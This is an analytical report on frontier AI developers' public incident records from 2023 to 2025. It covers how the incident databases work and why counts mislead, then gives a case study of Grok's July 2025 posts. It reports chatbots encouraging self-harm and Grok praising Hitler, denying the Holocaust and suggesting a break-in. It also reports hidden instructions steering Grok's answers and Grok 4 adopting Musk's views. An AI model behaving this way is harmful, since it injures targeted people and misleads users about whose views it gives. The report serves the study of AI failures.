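# The public incident records of frontier AI developers, 2023–2025

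## What counts as an incident and who keeps the record

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Six of them, all American, offer the public a chatbot under their own brand: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Meta AI), xAI (Grok), Anthropic (Claude) and Microsoft (Copilot). Between 2023 and 2025, all six had failures that the press reported. The best known are Grok's antisemitic posts, Meta's internal rules on how chatbots could talk to minors, and an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI withdrew. Some of these companies have a longer or worse public record than others. The difference may point to carelessness, but a company with more users or more journalists watching it would also have more public failures.

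A developer makes a chatbot by training a language model to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, then training it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers until it behaves like an assistant. The developer also gives the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that staff can rewrite without retraining. To update the chatbot, the developer retrains the model or replaces it, usually under the same product name, so large numbers of users can encounter the new behaviour within days.

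### Incidents, hazards, developers and deployers

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a nonprofit collection of harmful events involving AI. It launched in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by the time CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as any "alleged" harm or near harm to people, their property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated.

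"Alleged" means that the editors collect what public sources claim without judging whether it is true. An AI system counts as implicated if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it, even if other causes mattered more. A near harm is an event that something outside the system stopped, such as when a bank employee halts a transfer to a fraudster who cloned a relative's voice. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't qualify, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. For chatbots, the editors look for a bad answer that also had a consequence, such as a user relying on it, private information getting out, or psychological injury. A weakness that nobody has yet exploited goes into a separate category of "issues".

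The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, defines incidents more narrowly. Its paper *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The halted bank transfer is therefore an incident for the AIID but, on the OECD's wording, at most a hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the same split across laws and databases generally. The AIID's wider definition is better for comparing companies, because a close call is evidence about a company's precautions even when luck prevented the harm.

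Describing responsibility requires two more terms. The developer is the organisation that built the AI system, and the deployer is the person or organisation that put it to use in the incident. In Incident 1577, listed among new AIID records in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a court sanctioned a lawyer in Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines over citation errors from ChatGPT. OpenAI was the developer and the lawyer was the deployer. In Incident 1510, from the same list, Meta was both developer and deployer of an AI support bot that reportedly enabled people to take over high-profile Instagram accounts. A search by developer would return the first case under OpenAI and the second under Meta without showing this difference, although the first harm also required a lawyer to file the citations. The distinction is even less clear for Microsoft, which built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models.

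### How an event gets into the databases

An AIID record usually starts when someone reads a news article and submits it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from only 123 named contributors. An editor then checks that the source describes a specific event, that an AI system helped to cause it, that there was harm or near harm, and that the evidence is adequate. If the event already has a record, the editor adds the article to it as a further report. Later lawsuits, fines and apologies normally go there too, so an event should count once even if news coverage continues for years. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools records from three databases, applies the same rule.

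Repeated failures are harder to classify. AIID editors can file a new event as a "variant" of an old one if the system, causes and harms are much the same, or open a new record if merging would hide something important. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether, in general, repeats of one failure count as one incident or many. The question matters a good deal for chatbots because a single faulty update can go wrong in thousands of conversations.

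The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-intelligence platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small OpenAI language model discards AI-related groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The pipeline then classifies the articles individually and uses the most common label. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file and decides whether to merge them. The OECD reports that about 1,000 AI-related events enter the pipeline each day and 10 to 30 come out.

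The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gathers articles for only four days after an event, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories. The monitor's labels are also inconsistent. On 5 December 2026 it listed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff and police had prevented any loss and the OECD's own definition requires actual harm. The same day, it listed an investor's warning about human extinction as a hazard.

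This explains much of the gap in size between the two collections. When Mengesha and colleagues compared them, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) left the OECD monitor out of its study of 499 incidents because the monitor is curated automatically and uses a broader definition. The AIID is the safer source for counting distinct events. The OECD monitor is closer to a gauge of press coverage, and the OECD calls it a "media discourse monitor".

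A third resource, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, labels the AIID's roughly 1,600 records by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. It collects no incidents of its own, so it omits any that are missing from the AIID. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), Mylius, who built the tool, describes how Anthropic's Claude processes each incident in two passes. In the first, the model summarises the incident and identifies the reported harms. In the second, it rates their severity in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, without seeing the original reports' commentary, because that commentary had caused misclassifications. Spot-checks suggested that the rating differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two experts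 agree with each other, but it has not yet published the study.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both provide for mandatory incident reports to authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires those reports to be public, and that SB 53 covers only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on the press to count incidents.

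### What a count is made of

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three things: how widely people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how likely the harm is to come to light. Written as an equation:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate**

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as users, conversations or public replies. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the reporting rate is the share of those events that reach the public record. By definition, multiplying the three gives the number of harmful events in the public record. Three invented developers illustrate how these factors affect a comparison of records.

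| Developer | Conversations | Harmful events per million | Harmful events | Reporting rate | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | 1 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| B | 50 million | 1 | 50 | 4% | 2 |
| C | 50 million | 5 | 250 | 4% | 10 |

A and B are equally safe per conversation, but A has ten times as many recorded incidents because it is used four times as much and heavier coverage makes its incidents two and a half times as likely to be recorded. C is five times as dangerous per conversation as A but has half as many recorded incidents. Calculating the harm rate from an incident count requires dividing by both usage and the reporting rate. An error in either causes a proportional error in the result, so if nobody knows the reporting rate to within a factor of ten, nobody knows the harm rate that precisely either.

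AIID entries also vary in how many harmful events they cover, from a single death to hundreds of instances.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate changes in exposure from changes in the harm rate using real data. They examined how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching AIID entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over the same period, they estimate, such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. On those figures, the harm rate fell from 60% to about 33% while the number of records rose sixfold. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's statistics about its own users and models to every company's chatbot. The researchers' simulation gave only a 58.6% probability that exposure grew while the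 harm rate fell. But even if the estimates are far off, only a tiny fraction of the bad responses is recorded. A modest shift in press attention could therefore affect the number of records far more than any change in the chatbots.

The same exercise shows how fast a harm rate can change. Mengesha and colleagues put the share of acceptable responses from ChatGPT's default model in these conversations at about 40% until July 2025, 80% in August and September, and 92% from October, though the product's name stayed the same. A harm rate applies to a particular version at a particular date, and a total for 2023 to 2025 combines systems that behaved quite differently.

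The reporting rate is the least visible of the three factors. An event reaches a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises the AI system's part in it, keeps a record and gets that record to a person who reports it, and the database then picks up the report. Events can be lost at each stage, and the losses compound. Mengesha and colleagues' example of an event with a high chance of inclusion is an American chatbot producing a shocking output that goes viral and draws a company statement. Harms that build up slowly have a low chance of inclusion. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a discrete event to report.

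Attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, describes two opposite effects on the AIID: public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes individual failures less newsworthy. The study suggests that the second effect, which leads to underreporting, is probably much stronger. The editors' choices also affect the record. Atherton's batch of 148 new records from May to July 2026 contains a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton searched Kosovo's local press, and Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or at a company.

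Aviation has the same difficulty with voluntary reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cites NASA's statement that its voluntary reporting system cannot be used to estimate total frequency. Atherton and McGregor ask researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure and a clear account of coverage bias.

### Frequency, severity and response

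A reliable harm rate would show only how often a developer's systems do harm. It would not measure severity, which depends on how bad the harm was for each person affected and how many people it reached. A chatbot that mildly misleads a million users and one that contributes to a single death differ on both counts, and there is no neutral way to weigh one against the other. Mylius does not treat a rating in one of the tracker's ten categories as equal to the same rating in another.

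A response is what the company said and did once it or the public knew about the problem. The company can suspend or correct the system, investigate, compensate people or change its procedures. It can also publish a post-mortem, which explains what failed, why, and what the company will change. The databases contain little information about responses. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 AIID incidents and found only 48 with a tagged response. The number is low partly because AIID's editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and looked for official public acknowledgements.

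A company may also reply publicly without improving safety. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which draws on 9,705 entries from three incident databases, distinguishes constructive risk controls from posturing and from disputes over the allegation. Judging a response therefore requires checking what the company changed in each case.

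## Four explanations of why the records differ

People who compare developers' records usually explain the differences in one of four ways. The first is that some companies are less careful, testing less and tolerating more risk. The second is that the most used product has the most chances to go wrong. The third is that the type of product matters, because a bot that replies in public on a social network creates risks that a coding assistant doesn't. The fourth, held by some researchers, is that reporting is too uneven to rank developers by their public records.

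In the equation above, the scale explanation concerns exposure, the reporting explanation concerns the reporting rate, and the care and product explanations both concern the harm rate. Because the three factors multiply, several explanations can be true at once, and the disagreement is over which accounts for most of the gap.

### Care

In July 2025, safety researchers at two rival companies publicly criticised xAI. A version of Grok had just praised Hitler on X, Elon Musk's social network, and xAI had then released its successor, Grok 4, without a system card. A system card is a developer's report on what a new model can do, how the developer tested it for dangers and what the tests found.

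Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" in a thread that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #125*. Barak considered the Hitler posts the smallest problem. xAI had published no safety evaluations, and it was unclear whether it had done any safety training. The model gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and its "companion mode" amplified the emotional dependence that chatbots already cause. Barak argued that everyday safety and preventing catastrophes often require the same practices: testing models, publishing the results, researching fixes and monitoring models after release. He argued that a company that neglects them now will be badly prepared when the risks are larger.

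Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's launch of Grok 4 "reckless" in posts quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" too, but said that they at least assessed safety before release and documented what they found. Google and OpenAI had both recently released models before publishing the system cards, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Nolan also notes that xAI had signed commitments at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments, so on that reading it broke its own promise as well as an industry custom.

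Barak and Marks both worked for competitors, which Barak acknowledged while denying that competition was the motive. Anyone could check the claim that xAI had published no system card, so their jobs matter mainly for the suggestion that xAI had done no testing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The missing system card therefore showed that xAI was secretive, but not how much testing it had done.

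Former employees have since made similar complaints. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that one told an interviewer that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. Both saw the company from inside, but the first is anonymous and Kim is making his allegations in a lawsuit against his former employer.

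Repeated failures also support the explanation that some developers take less care than others. Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* treats the July posts as the third and worst in a series of failures at xAI, after an instruction not to criticise particular people and an episode in which Grok fixated on South Africa. One such failure could be bad luck, but three suggest that the company wasn't fixing whatever allowed them.

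Sarah Constantin, a writer whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #125*, identified an important gap in this argument. xAI may not have been careful enough, or nobody may know how to guarantee that a model will never behave this way, and she thought both could be true. If xAI was careless, boycotts and bad publicity can address the problem and the episode is little evidence about other developers, but if the problem is unsolved, any of them could be next. Care can explain why the records differ only if other companies were already taking precautions that would have prevented these failures. The difference in care is also one of degree. An index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in summer 2025 that every major developer lacked a robust safety strategy, as Nolan reports.

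### Scale

ChatGPT appeared in more AIID records in 2025 than any other tool. It was involved in 35 of that year's 346 incidents, while Grok, Claude and Gemini were involved in 11 each, according to an analysis by the research and news site Cybernews, reported in the Indian technology magazine Voice&Data. CIOL, another Indian technology outlet, attributed ChatGPT's lead more to its reach than to technical weakness. Most of the incidents, it argued, involved no new method of attack and depended on people trusting what they saw or heard. A tool with millions of daily users will be involved in more misuse, misunderstanding and overreliance than an equally safe tool with few users. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, likewise found it unsurprising that the dominant companies appear most often in incident reports.

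OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made the same argument. In January 2026, Elon Musk shared a post linking ChatGPT to nine deaths and told people not to let their loved ones use it, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026). Altman replied that almost a billion people used ChatGPT and that some of them "may be in very fragile mental states", as NDTV reported. With that many users, some would die by suicide after talking to ChatGPT even if it never made anyone's condition worse. Nine deaths therefore can't show that ChatGPT is dangerous without an estimate of how many deaths to expect among similar people who didn't use it.

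But ChatGPT could have played a part in those nine deaths however many people use it. A company that knows it has many fragile users also has a stronger reason to take precautions, so how careful it was still matters. Altman was inconsistent about raw counts. He went on to cite more than 50 deaths in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system from Musk's company Tesla, without saying how far people had driven with it.

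If scale is the main explanation, incidents should rise roughly in proportion to use, and the differences between companies should shrink once incidents are divided by use. The Cybernews figures don't fit this well. Gemini has the second-largest share of users, as Mengesha and colleagues note, but it appeared in eleven records, the same number as Claude and Grok. The tie may mean little, because eleven is a small number and most of the 346 records named no tool.

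### Product

Two equally careful companies could have very different records if one sold a coding assistant and the other ran a bot on a social network. The coding assistant usually answers one programmer, who can test the code before relying on it. The bot answers strangers, some of whom are trying to provoke it, and its replies are public immediately.

xAI's own account of the July posts supports this explanation. The company traced them to instructions for the reply bot on X, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Among other things, the instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. According to xAI, this made the bot reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. The same instructions would probably do far less damage in a coding tool, where users rarely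 supply hateful material for the model to imitate.

Companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, carry a different risk. Mengesha and colleagues report that Character.AI, the largest such platform, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, while ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by the end of that year. But character platforms are popular with teenagers, and their makers design them to agree with users and validate their thinking. Teenagers also account for most of the high-profile suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a role. User counts don't reflect this difference, and the researchers suggest analysing teenagers and character platforms separately.

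The effects of product and care are hard to separate because companies choose what to build. xAI's staff wrote the instructions for the reply bot, and Barak cited the companion mode as evidence of irresponsibility. If a company could see the danger in a design and launched it without suitable protection, the design explains how the harm happened, but carelessness explains why the company allowed it. The product explanation is more convincing when a company took the usual precautions and failed anyway, or when several companies with similar products had similar failures. If it is right, similar products will have similar incidents at different companies, and a company's safer products will have better records than its riskier ones.

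### Reporting

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026), Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues that incident counts can't be interpreted on their own because they lack a denominator, a measure of exposure. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. The count is the same in all four cases, and a difference between two companies' counts is just as ambiguous.

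Better data would solve only part of the problem, because the rate of harm also depends on the denominator chosen. Santoro notes that in a hospital, one could divide harms by every output of an AI system, every clinical decision it informed or every patient visit in which it was active. Each choice gives a different rate for the same harms and implies a different view of who is responsible. Similarly, if two chatbots each have a million users and ten harmful events, but people send the first one ten times as many messages, its rate of harm per message is a tenth of the second's, even though their rates per user are the same.

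Santoro makes an exception for self-driving cars because regulators can know both the crashes and the miles driven. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this more complete record with self-driving incidents in the AIID, month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions in a month, while the AIID never recorded more than four incidents. The AIID's counts also gave almost no indication of when collisions were rising or falling. Their correlation with the state's counts was only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.199 at most, which was still not statistically significant.

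This is the best evidence for the reporting explanation, but it concerns timing, and a database could miss monthly changes and still show which company has the most crashes. Some of the mismatch may also come from differences in scope, because the AIID's self-driving incidents included Tesla crashes under human supervision and a few events outside California.

Other evidence suggests that reporting also differs between companies. The AI Incident Database (2025) contrasted Grok's antisemitic posts, which drew outsized attention, with a little-noticed series of reportedly AI-generated recordings in Burkina Faso. Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton, the AIID editor, told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tool used to make the scams. Harms that people may have caused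 with other companies' models therefore appear only in Meta's record. Companies that spend more on detection also find more violations, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes, so a careful developer that publishes its findings can appear worse than one that doesn't look for violations.

Mengesha and colleagues make this argument but still think harms can be measured. They combine imperfect sources, and decline to estimate a harm only when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. They prefer to study one kind of harm over time, because a constant bias cancels out of the trend. In a comparison between companies, the bias cancels out only if reporters and databases treat those companies alike. These researchers and Santoro are not fully independent of one another. The AIID, MIT FutureTech and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact are collaborating on the monitoring work, people from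 all three wrote both monitoring papers, and Santoro advised the project.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

The four explanations lead to different expectations about the same evidence.

| Explanation | Differences after dividing by use | Foreseeable failures | Repeated failures | Equal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Remain | Common at careless companies | Same causes recur at one company | Careless companies' models do worse |
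| Scale | Mostly disappear | No difference between companies | In proportion to use | Popular models do no worse |
| Product | Remain between types of product | Depend on the design | Recur in similar products at any company | Models differ less than finished products |
| Reporting | Too uncertain to rank | No clear prediction | Partly reflect continued press interest | Results need not match the public record |

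Dividing incidents by number of users is the most direct way to test whether scale explains the difference. If a small product still has far more incidents per user than a large one, scale can't be the main reason. If the gap disappears, care and product explain little, unless uneven reporting is hiding a real difference. Press coverage could easily account for a twofold gap, but much less easily for a hundredfold one.

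Knowing whether a developer could have foreseen a failure helps to separate carelessness from bad luck. The evidence has to predate the failure, and could be an employee's warning, published research or the same mistake at another company. Carelessness would be a less convincing explanation if outside experts were as surprised as the developer and no known precaution would have helped.

Popular products will have repeated incidents however careful their makers are, so a second harmful answer is only weak evidence of carelessness. The evidence is stronger if the company already knew about the cause and the same cause produced another incident. A lasting fix is evidence against carelessness. The product explanation would be less plausible if one company kept having similar failures across unrelated products, or if competitors ran the same kind of product for years without them.

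Researchers can give the same prompts to each developer's model, which removes the influence of user numbers and press attention. If the developers with the worst public records also did worst on such a test, neither scale nor reporting could fully explain those records. Similar scores would be evidence against differences in care, at least in how the companies trained their models. They would be weaker evidence about differences in product, because such tests often leave out the system prompt and the public setting in which a bot like Grok operates.

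## xAI: Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, offers Grok in two forms. People can use it privately, through an app, a website or a tab on X. They can also tag the account @grok in a thread on X, where the bot's answer appears publicly among the other replies. Research that *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) summarises found that people mostly tag Grok to look something up, check a fact or join an argument. The antisemitic posts of July 2025 came from this public bot.

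### From the 4 July announcement to the apology

In June 2025, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. On 21 June, he asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions of people, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. That weekend, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published system prompt, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

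Users noticed a difference in Grok's answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated the software behind the public Grok bot. It was already Tuesday morning in Poland, where users who asked about Polish politicians received obscene insults. A day earlier the bot had answered such questions neutrally, according to *MechaHitler*, a video documentary by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

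The posts that made headlines began at about 8 a.m. Pacific time. An account with a stolen profile photo and an invented, Jewish-sounding name had celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods, apparently to provoke outrage. Users tagged Grok, which pointed out the surname and added a catchphrase antisemites use to imply that Jews are always to blame. When a user asked what the phrase meant, Grok wrote that people with such surnames keep turning up in far-left activism. Another user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. In a later reply, it said he would round people up, strip them of their rights and send them to camps.

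Over the next few hours the bot called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D, and denied that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. It also wrote violent rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator on X, and suggested how to break into his home. Sixteen senators later wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Their letter appears in *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand Answers about Grok’s Blatant Antisemitic Language on X* (2025), a press release from Senator John Hickenlooper's office.

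The screenshots that circulated can't show what share of Grok's replies were hateful. As Mowshowitz pointed out the next day, users had unlimited attempts and shared the most shocking results, and a message to Grok can contain hidden instructions that don't appear in a screenshot. Grok was also inconsistent, praising Hitler in one reply and calling him a genocidal monster in the next. But baiting by users doesn't explain all of the hateful replies, because Grok sometimes made Nazi references that nobody had asked for, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

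xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific, about 16 hours after the update. That evening the bot's account announced that the company was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. In Turkey, a court blocked some of Grok's content because the bot had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Poland announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission over the insults to its politicians, according to Maginative. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned on 9 July, but no direct evidence connects her departure to the posts.

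Musk launched Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, as planned, while the public bot was still suspended. xAI apologised on 12 July for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and explained what had gone wrong. Three days later it admitted two more problems, both in Grok 4 (quoted in Willison, 2025). When users asked the new model for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said and adopted that view. The company fixed both problems by changing the prompts again.

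### The cause xAI gave

According to xAI, the update of 7 July changed code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that prepares the text the model receives before it writes a reply. The change accidentally added a set of old instructions that the company had retired. Some of them concerned the content of Grok's replies:

- Mention any news, backstory or world event related to the post.
- Avoid obvious or simple reactions.
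- Be "maximally based", internet slang for saying what you think whatever others make of it, and seek the truth.
- Tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct.
- Be extremely sceptical, and don't defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

The style instructions required Grok to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, reply like a human, keep the reply engaging, and leave out links and citations. xAI's staff then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones produced the bad replies. They blamed the line about not fearing to offend, the line about reflecting the post's tone, and the line about being human and engaging.

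On this account, a hateful reply came about as follows:

1. A user tagged @grok in a thread that already contained hostile or extremist posts.
2. xAI's software combined the thread with Grok's standing instructions, and the faulty code added the retired ones.
3. The model therefore received hateful text together with instructions to match its tone, be engaging and not worry about giving offence.
4. It wrote a reply in the same spirit, when it should have refused or answered responsibly.
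5. The reply appeared in the thread, where the next person to tag Grok could build on it.

80,000 Hours suggests that the incident may have worsened because Grok picked up the persona from coverage of its own posts. Grok can search X for current information, and on 8 July X was full of screenshots of Grok praising Hitler. xAI has not confirmed this explanation, but the surname problem in Grok 4 shows that such a feedback loop was possible.

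In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, gave the same explanation in a letter to members of the House of Representatives. In the letter, which Jewish Insider obtained, she called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that the underlying model had "remained unaffected throughout" and that xAI had not altered its parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

### Was the underlying model at fault?

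Two observations support xAI's account. Grok's tone changed within hours of the update, and people who used Grok privately reported nothing similar, as Mowshowitz noted at the time. If the whole model had become antisemitic, private users should have seen antisemitic replies too.

On the day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to find a system prompt that would make Grok neither excessively left-wing nor "mechahitler". He said he had failed because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the training that comes before any instructions. Musk's post and xAI's statement can both be true if the training had made the model liable to produce the behaviour and the retired instructions triggered it. In that case, Lim was right that the update did not affect the model, but the model was still part of the cause.

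Outside researchers disagreed about how much a prompt could explain. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. Mowshowitz also leaned towards fine-tuning, and was confident that the same prompt would not have made ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini behave this way.

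Messing and Mowshowitz commented before xAI had disclosed the retired instructions, when suspicion centred on the published line about politically incorrect claims. The instructions that xAI later blamed were much more dangerous, because they told the bot to imitate whoever it was talking to. This weakens the argument that no prompt could have caused the posts, but it doesn't affect Messing's other point, that a developer should train a model not to produce hate speech, or at least run a separate program to detect it. Messing said that relying on a system prompt would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

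xAI's account also has difficulty with what happened before the update. By Mowshowitz's chronology, Grok was already telling users that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood and filled its films with progressive ideology before it began praising Hitler. xAI had changed the published prompt deliberately that weekend. If that change encouraged the Hollywood replies, the "bug" accounts only for the final escalation.

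xAI called the old instructions "deprecated", a word that normally describes code that developers once used and have since retired. If the instructions had once run on X without producing Nazi posts, something else must have changed, and the model is an obvious candidate. 80,000 Hours found what it calls decent evidence that xAI had quietly switched the bot to a new reasoning model that weekend. However, the documentary describes the instructions as a shelved draft that was never meant for public use. In that case, there was no earlier trouble-free period to explain.

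The retired instructions very probably set off the events of 8 July, given the timing and the normal behaviour of private Grok. It is much less certain how far a better-trained model would have resisted them, because xAI described its experiments only in outline. The weakness may not be unique to xAI. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, had found earlier in 2025 that models from Meta and Google also showed "concerning" antisemitic and anti-Israel bias.

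### Earlier failures and the safeguards xAI promised

By July 2025, xAI had already faced two public scandals that year over Grok's instructions. In February, users found that Grok would name Musk and Donald Trump as deserving the death penalty, and xAI added an instruction to stop it. Two days later, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation saw another instruction in its displayed reasoning, telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

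xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change thinking it would help, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. But The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April, Grok had not gone back to naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation. Either something other than the published prompt was steering Grok's answers, or the model itself had changed.

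On 14 May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about baseball, taxes and a picture of a dog. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific, that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who made the change, and Gruber (2025) mocked it for the omission. The next day, Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this to the same modification.

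xAI then promised three safeguards. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

Publishing the prompts could not have prevented the July posts. The code added the retired instructions separately, so anyone reading the published prompt would have missed them. Outsiders focused on the line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed late on 8 July, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. After investigating, xAI blamed other lines. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the revised prompt restored a version of the removed line, allowing such claims if Grok had empirical evidence for them.

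A review should have caught the update if the review requirement covered everything sent to the model. The requirement may have covered only the prompt file, so that an engineer could change Grok's instructions through the surrounding code without triggering a review. xAI didn't say what the requirement covered. Comparing the complete text sent to the model before and after the update would have exposed the extra instructions. xAI also says that it tests the assembled bot before releasing changes, using the kinds of users the bot meets on X. Either the company didn't run those tests on this update or the tests missed a serious change in behaviour. Afterwards, xAI added pre-release checks and simulated the threads that had caused the problem.

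Round-the-clock monitoring is the safeguard that most clearly failed. A monitoring team can switch off a bot that is praising Hitler without knowing why it is doing so. By xAI's timeline, staff noticed the bad replies only on the morning of 8 July, although Polish users had been receiving obscene ones for hours. More than seven hours passed between the start of the surname posts and the suspension. If the monitoring team existed by then, it either wasn't watching the public replies or lacked the authority to act on them quickly.

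The senators asked xAI in their letter which checks it had actually introduced after May. Senator Jacky Rosen, who led the letter, later said that the company had failed to answer any of its questions, according to her office. The House members did receive a reply, the letter from Lim, and one of them, Tom Suozzi, called it thorough.

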